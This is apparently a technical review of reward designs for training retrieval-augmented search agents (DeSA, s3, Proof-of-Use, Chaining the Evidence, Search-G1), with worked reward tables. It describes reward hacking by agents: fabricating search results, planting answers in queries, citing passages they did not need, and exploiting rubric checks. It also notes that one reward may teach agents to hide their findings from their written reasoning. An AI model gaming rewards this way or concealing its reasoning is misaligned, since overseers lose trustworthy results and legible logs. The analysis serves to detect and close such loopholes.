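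Some models also invented search results by writing text between the markers reserved for retrieved documents without sending a query. The team had to add a format rule against this.

The choice of questions probably also helped keep the finished agent searching. The team left out questions that a Qwen2.5 model with a search engine had answered correctly in fewer than ten attempts, so few easy questions remained. Even so, Wu and colleagues found rollouts in their audit in which R1-Searcher did not search, and most of its answers in those rollouts were wrong.

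### A reward for retrieving the answer

DeSA, the training method in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, pays for what the search returns. Its first stage uses retrieval recall as the reward:

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the retrieved text contains a reference answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second stage trains the resulting model further with the ordinary exact-match reward. The table shows percentages for the 3-billion-parameter agent. A flawed rollout is one with a skipped, repeated or invalid search.

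| Agent | Flawed rollouts | Retrieval recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 23.36 | 59.50 | 36.0 |
| DeSA after stage 1 | 14.60 | 62.55 | 29.2 |
| DeSA after stage 2 | 6.96 | 64.50 | 40.3 |

The second stage halved the rate of flawed rollouts, although it used the same exact-match reward that the paper identifies as their cause. This suggests that an outcome reward can keep an agent searching well once it has learned to, even if the reward is poor at teaching search from scratch.

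The smaller DeSA agent averaged 0.363 on exact match over the seven question sets, against 0.336 for Search-R1. At 7 billion parameters, the scores were 0.418 and 0.396. Half of the smaller agent's lead comes from the tiny Bamboogle set, and without it the averages are 0.366 and 0.353. DeSA did worse than Search-R1 on Natural Questions.

The team also trained an agent in a single stage, with half the reward for recall and half for exact match. It averaged 0.350, about midway between Search-R1 and DeSA. They conclude that mixing the two rewards confuses training. But two-stage training beat single-stage training by only 1.3 points, or 0.9 without Bamboogle, so the case for separate stages is modest. A finer reward, the share of retrieved documents that contain an answer, gave 0.354.

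The first stage also has to end early. After about 50 updates, exact match fell abruptly while recall kept rising, because the reward did not depend on the answer. Agents that started the second stage from update 100 or 200 took longer to recover and trained less stably.

The recall reward may also reward the use of memory, though this is an inference from the formula that the DeSA experiments did not test. Suppose the agent remembers where Jørn Utzon was born and sends the query "Jørn Utzon born Copenhagen". The retriever looks for passages close to the query, so including the city makes it more likely to return passages that mention Copenhagen. Any such passage earns the reward, even one about a church he designed there. An unsure agent could list four Danish cities in one query. The table gives the rewards for four made-up rollouts that all answer "Copenhagen" in the correct format.

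| What the agent did | Outcome reward | R1-Searcher, stage 1 | DeSA, stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered without searching | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Searched for the building's roof and ignored the results | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Put "Copenhagen" in the query and retrieved a passage about the church | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Searched for Utzon's birthplace and read it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A trainer could look for this by counting rollouts in which a reference answer appears in a query before it appears in the question or any retrieved passage. Withholding the recall reward from those rollouts would close the loophole, but it would sometimes penalise an agent that worked the answer out from clues.

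### Credit for the query that found the evidence

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (October 2026), which is unrelated to DeSA despite the similar title, Huang, Hou and colleagues compared several ways of rewarding retrieval. They built 14,000 training questions of one to four steps from Wikidata relations and recorded which Wikipedia passages support each step. This let them check whether an agent had retrieved the evidence for every step, which can't be done by searching for the final answer's text.

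Their coverage score is the share of a question's steps for which the agent has retrieved all the supporting passages. A stricter version counts a step only if the agent has also covered the steps it depends on. For example, one question asks for the dynasty of the father of Burma's monarch of 1171–1174. A search returned passages showing that the monarch was Naratheinkha and that Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty, but none showing that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father. Coverage is therefore 2/3, and the stricter score is 1/3. The stricter version withholds credit for steps that depend on a link the agent filled in from memory. Huang and colleagues also tested answer match, which is essentially DeSA's recall reward.

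All three scores pay only for new progress, so sending the same query again earns nothing.

They then compared two ways of using the credit. The first adds it to the final reward for the whole rollout, with a weight of 0.25. Suppose five rollouts all give wrong answers worth zero, but one has retrieved two of the three facts. That rollout gets a bonus of 0.17, and after GRPO rescales the group's rewards, its advantage is about +1.79. This advantage applies to every token the agent wrote, including the wrong answer. The second method leaves the outcome advantage unchanged and adds credit only to the words of the query that found the evidence.

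The table gives average F1 on the seven question sets for agents built on Qwen3-4B.

| Retrieval score | Added to the whole rollout | Credited to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.82 | 52.96 |

Training on outcome alone gave an F1 of 51.25. Simple coverage credited to the query scored highest. The stricter version guards better against links supplied from memory, so a trainer who cares more about grounding than about F1 might still prefer it, but nobody has tested whether it makes agents rely less on memory.

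Answer match does about as well as coverage on some sets and needs no annotated evidence. When credited to the query, it was slightly ahead on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and PopQA. Coverage led by 3.6 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1.6 on MuSiQue, where an agent has to find more than the page with the final answer. Huang and colleagues used these test sets when making development decisions, so small differences are weak evidence.

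They also examined where the gain came from, using annotated questions kept out of training. The agent trained with coverage credit retrieved more of the supporting evidence than the outcome-only agent. When the two had retrieved similar amounts, their answers were about equally accurate. So the agent learned from the reward to find more evidence, but there was little sign that it used the evidence better.

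### The gain over plain retrieval

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, split the agent in two. A 7-billion-parameter searcher writes queries and selects documents, and a frozen language model, which training never changes, reads them and answers. The searcher's reward is the improvement over plain retrieval, meaning the top three documents for the original question:

$$\mathrm{GBR}(Q) = \mathrm{Acc}(G(Q, D_{\text{searcher}}), A) - \mathrm{Acc}(G(Q, D_{\text{plain}}), A)$$

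Here GBR stands for "gain beyond RAG", $G$ is the frozen model, and $D$ is the set of documents it receives. Acc is 1 if the model's answer to question $Q$ contains or matches the reference answer $A$.

The searcher can't earn a positive gain on a question that the frozen model already gets right with plain retrieval. Suppose the frozen model has memorized that Utzon was born in Copenhagen and gives that answer after reading the three plain documents. If it gives the same answer with the searcher's documents, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0, however good the search was. If the searcher's documents lead it to a wrong answer, the gain is 0 − 1 = −1. For an obscure architect, the model might answer wrongly with plain retrieval and correctly with the searcher's documents, for a gain of 1 − 0 = 1.

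In practice such questions never enter training, because Jiang and colleagues computed the plain-retrieval score beforehand and kept only questions where it was zero. This filter and the removal of yes/no questions cut their pool from 169,615 questions to 70,286. The filter works much like the closed-book one but also removes questions that one ordinary search can answer.

In one case, the filter still lets the searcher earn reward for an answer from memory. Plain retrieval sometimes misleads the frozen model on a question it would otherwise answer correctly, and such a question passes the filter because its score is zero. The searcher can then earn a reward of 1 by returning documents that don't mislead the model, or possibly none, so that the model answers from memory. Jiang and colleagues do not measure how often this happens. A trainer could prevent most of it by also dropping questions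 that the frozen model answers correctly with no documents.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over six question sets (the usual seven without Bamboogle). In the Search-R1 column, the same frozen model receives the documents retrieved by the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent.

| Frozen model | No documents | Plain retrieval | Search-R1's documents | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3 | 48.5 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
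| Qwen2.5-14B | 34.5 | 50.6 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 38.9 | 51.1 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

s3's lead over Search-R1 was only one or two points, and on MuSiQue s3 trailed with all three models. But s3 trained on about 2,400 questions in 114 minutes, while Search-R1 used 170,000 questions and took 3,780 minutes on the same hardware. These figures appear to leave out the plain-retrieval runs used for the filter. The searcher also transferred well to medicine, where Claude 3 Haiku averaged 76.6% on five question sets with documents s3 found in a medical collection, compared with 71.8% with Search-R1's documents.

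A frozen answering model can't learn to phrase its answers for the scorer or become more willing to guess, both of which happened in Search-R1. It can still use its memory, though. Claude 3 Haiku answered 38.9% of the questions with no documents, so part of s3's score comes from memory, even though the searcher earned little reward for it.

### Judging and citing evidence in Proof-of-Use

The rewards described so far depend on what reaches the agent's context. Ma and colleagues designed Proof-of-Use to reward the agent for how it uses that material. After each tool response, the agent must state whether the results were helpful, yes or no, and cite the identifiers of the documents it considers useful. The training reward has three parts.

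The citation reward is +1 for a step if the verdict is well formed, the cited identifiers exist, and the agent cites documents only when it has said yes. Otherwise it is −1. The score for a rollout is the average over its steps, or zero if the agent never called a tool.

The perturbation reward tests the agent's yes-or-no verdict by altering the documents. If the agent said yes, the trainer replaces the cited documents with unrelated text. If it said no, the trainer replaces one document with an invented passage that seems relevant. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent says "yes" with the real documents and $q'$ the probability with the altered ones.

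$$R_{\text{pt}} = \begin{cases} q - q' & \text{if the agent said yes} \\ q' - q & \text{if the agent said no} \end{cases}$$

In the main experiments, the trainer runs this test on one step per rollout.

The answer reward combines a support score $S$, in which a language model judges how far the cited evidence supports the answer, with a correctness score $C$:

$$R_{\text{a}} = w\,S + (1-w)\,C, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(\tau-\bar c)}}$$

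Here $\bar c$ is a running average of correctness, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the weight $w$ changes. With $\kappa = 10$ and $\tau = 0.5$ (values chosen for illustration), $w$ is 0.95 when the agent is right 20% of the time and 0.10 when it is right 72% of the time. The agent earns most of this reward for supported answers early in training and for correct answers later. The total reward is the mean of the three parts, or −1 if the rollout is badly formatted.

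The perturbation reward checks whether the agent's verdict depends on the documents, but not whether its answer does. The table shows the rewards for correct answers to the Utzon question late in training, with $w = 0.1$ and a perturbation reward of 0.8 whenever the agent searches. The calculation gives no support score to an answer with no cited evidence, which is an assumption.

| What the agent did | Citation | Perturbation | Answer | Total |
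|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered without searching | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Retrieved useless passages, said so, and answered from memory | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Retrieved the birthplace, cited it, but would have said Copenhagen anyway | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Retrieved the birthplace, cited it and relied on it | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

Proof-of-Use strongly discourages skipping the search, but it barely discourages judging the passages honestly and then answering from memory. It also can't detect when an agent cites a passage it didn't need. A drop of only 0.1 in the perturbation reward on one rollout would cancel the difference between 0.90 and 0.93.

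The invented passages may themselves teach agents to accept any plausible text. They need only look relevant and may be false, and the agent gets more reward when they raise its confidence that the results are helpful. The planted falsehoods in *EchoSpec* succeeded because agents accepted plausible text.

The published scores mostly favour Proof-of-Use, but the agents in the comparison searched different sources. Each F1 score below comes from 512 questions.

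| Agent | Sources searched | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (base) | Local collection | 55.9 | 44.6 |
| DeepResearcher | Web | 52.8 | 59.7 |
| DeepResearcher retrained with Proof-of-Use's tools | Several | 50.3 | 61.2 |
| Proof-of-Use | Several | 54.9 | 68.3 |

Proof-of-Use scores a point below Search-R1 on HotpotQA and nearly 24 points above it on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Much of the second gap may come from differences other than the reward. Unlike Search-R1, Proof-of-Use trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and had a tool that looks up facts in Wikidata, one of the two sources used to build that question set. The retrained DeepResearcher is the fairer comparison because it had the same tools, and Proof-of-Use beat it by 4.6 points on HotpotQA and 7.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because Proof-of-Use first learned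 from example rollouts written by GPT-5. Those examples alone were not enough to produce its results, since a model trained only to imitate them scored 42.2 on HotpotQA and 37.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

Proof-of-Use scored highest on all seven question sets when a language model judged the answers, but its F1 was lower than another agent's on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and Bamboogle. Its training reward also used a language model to judge correctness, so it may have learned to give answers that such judges accept.

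The ablations changed one part of the reward at a time. Removing the support score made training unstable and often led to collapse. Replacing the shifting weight with a fixed average slowed learning and lowered the final score. Testing two steps per rollout instead of one gave steadier training and a higher final score, which Ma and colleagues take as confirmation that the perturbation reward works. All of these tests measure accuracy, and swapping the answers in the retrieved passages, then counting how often the trained agent follows the swapped answers, would be stronger confirmation.

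Ma and colleagues also tested both agents on the biomedical set BioASQ with a search tool neither had trained on. Proof-of-Use scored 45.6 and DeepResearcher 38.9. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered the scores to 43.9 and 31.8. Proof-of-Use's training evidently made it better at discarding a useless source, which is close to what the helpfulness verdict rewards.

### Support for every clue in the question

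On long browsing questions, an agent can take a different shortcut by checking only the last clue or two. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) address this in *Chaining the Evidence* with citation-aware rubric rewards. Before training, a language model breaks each question into short factual statements with blanks for the unknown names. The Utzon question would become "[person] designed the Sydney Opera House" and "[person] was born in [city]".

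A statement counts if it passes three checks by a judge model and a program.

1. The agent's final response names every blank in the statement.
2. The pages cited in the response support the completed statement.
3. A chain of supported statements connects it to the final answer.

An agent that cites a page showing that Utzon designed the building, but nothing about his birthplace, gets no credit for either statement, because nothing links the designer to Copenhagen. The rubric score is the share of statements that count, and the reward is

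$$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{outcome}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{outcome}}\,\hat R_{\text{rubric}}$$

where $\hat R_{\text{rubric}}$ is the rubric score divided by the highest in the group. A correct answer from memory with no citations earns 0.7, and one with full support earns up to 1. A wrong answer earns nothing, however well supported.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 synthetic questions, with rollouts limited to 64,000 tokens. The table shows the larger model's percentage accuracy on BrowseComp with limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

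| Training | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.2 | 20.5 |
| Then outcome reward | 16.0 | 18.9 |
| Then outcome and rubric reward | 17.9 | 24.8 |

When given more room to work, the agent trained on outcomes alone did worse than it had before reinforcement learning. It had learned to make fewer tool calls and to settle on an answer without checking the other clues. On a set of solved questions with about ten statements each, 4.0 statements per question were both supported by its cited pages and linked to the answer by a supported chain, compared with 5.2 for the agent trained on rubrics. Even the rubric-trained agent's cited pages left about a third of the statements unsupported, and the share rises to nearly half when it includes statements with no supported chain to the answer.

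In ablations on the 4-billion-parameter model, agents exploited the rubric. Without the connection check, they found names that matched individual statements but were unrelated to the answer, and BrowseComp accuracy fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. When wrong answers also earned the rubric reward, accuracy was 13.3%, below the 14.7% from outcome reward alone. This fits the worked example of the five wrong rollouts, where a bonus for retrieval also reinforced a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues also count at most 20 cited pages, to stop agents from citing everything they open.

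An agent can still remember the answer, search for a page that confirms it and cite that page for full reward. For many uses that is good enough, because a reader can check the claim. But the citation doesn't show that the agent would have changed its answer if the page had contradicted it, and rewarding the citation doesn't train the agent to do so.

### Search-G1 and the value of a direct answer

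Every reward above for retrieval or citations scores an answer from memory lower, even when the model can reliably answer without searching. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) instead rewards searching when the model needs to search and answering directly when it doesn't.

Cheng and colleagues estimate $b$, the chance that the current model can answer the question without searching, and $d$, the chance that deleting the retrieved passages just before it answers would change its answer. Measuring both for every rollout would take many extra runs, so they measure them on a separate set of questions and train two small classifiers to predict them from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They repeat the measurements and refit the classifiers as training changes the model.

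A correct answer then earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda\, d\,(1-b) - \eta\,\mathbb{I}[n > 1] & \text{after a search} \\ 1 + \alpha\, b & \text{without a search} \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is again the number of searches and $\lambda$, $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Wrong answers always earn less than correct ones. The table uses invented values of 0.5 for $\lambda$ and $\alpha$, with at most one search per rollout.

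| What the agent did | Familiar question ($b = 0.9$) | Unfamiliar question ($b = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without searching | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| Searched and relied on the passages ($d = 0.9$) | 1.045 | 1.405 |
| Searched perfunctorily ($d = 0.1$) | 1.005 | 1.045 |

The model earns the most reward by answering directly when a question is familiar and by searching and reading when it is not. A perfunctory search earns the least in both cases. Whether answering from memory counts as a fault therefore depends on what the model knows, and the reward needs no fixed penalty for the first search.

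This balance disappears if every rollout in a group searches once and is correct. The factor $1-b$ is then the same for all of them, and GRPO divides it out when it rescales the group. On the familiar question, 1.045 then gets a clearly positive advantage and 1.005 a clearly negative one. An agent that always searches is therefore strongly encouraged to depend on its passages but not to stop searching.

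According to Cheng and colleagues, Search-G1 was as accurate as other agents on four question sets and searched less than the other search agents in the main comparisons. They also ran the same kind of test as the swapped answer, replacing the fact that gives the answer in the retrieved text and counting how often the agent kept its original answer. Search-G1 followed the changed evidence more often than the agents it was compared with.

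The replacement test could help expose a weakness in the deletion measure. When Cheng and colleagues delete the passages, they leave the agent's reasoning in place. An agent that reads "Copenhagen" in a passage and writes it in its reasoning will still answer Copenhagen after the deletion, so it scores as if it had ignored the passage. It would score higher if it had read the passage but written nothing down. The reward could therefore teach agents to keep their findings out of their written reasoning, which would make their logs harder to check.
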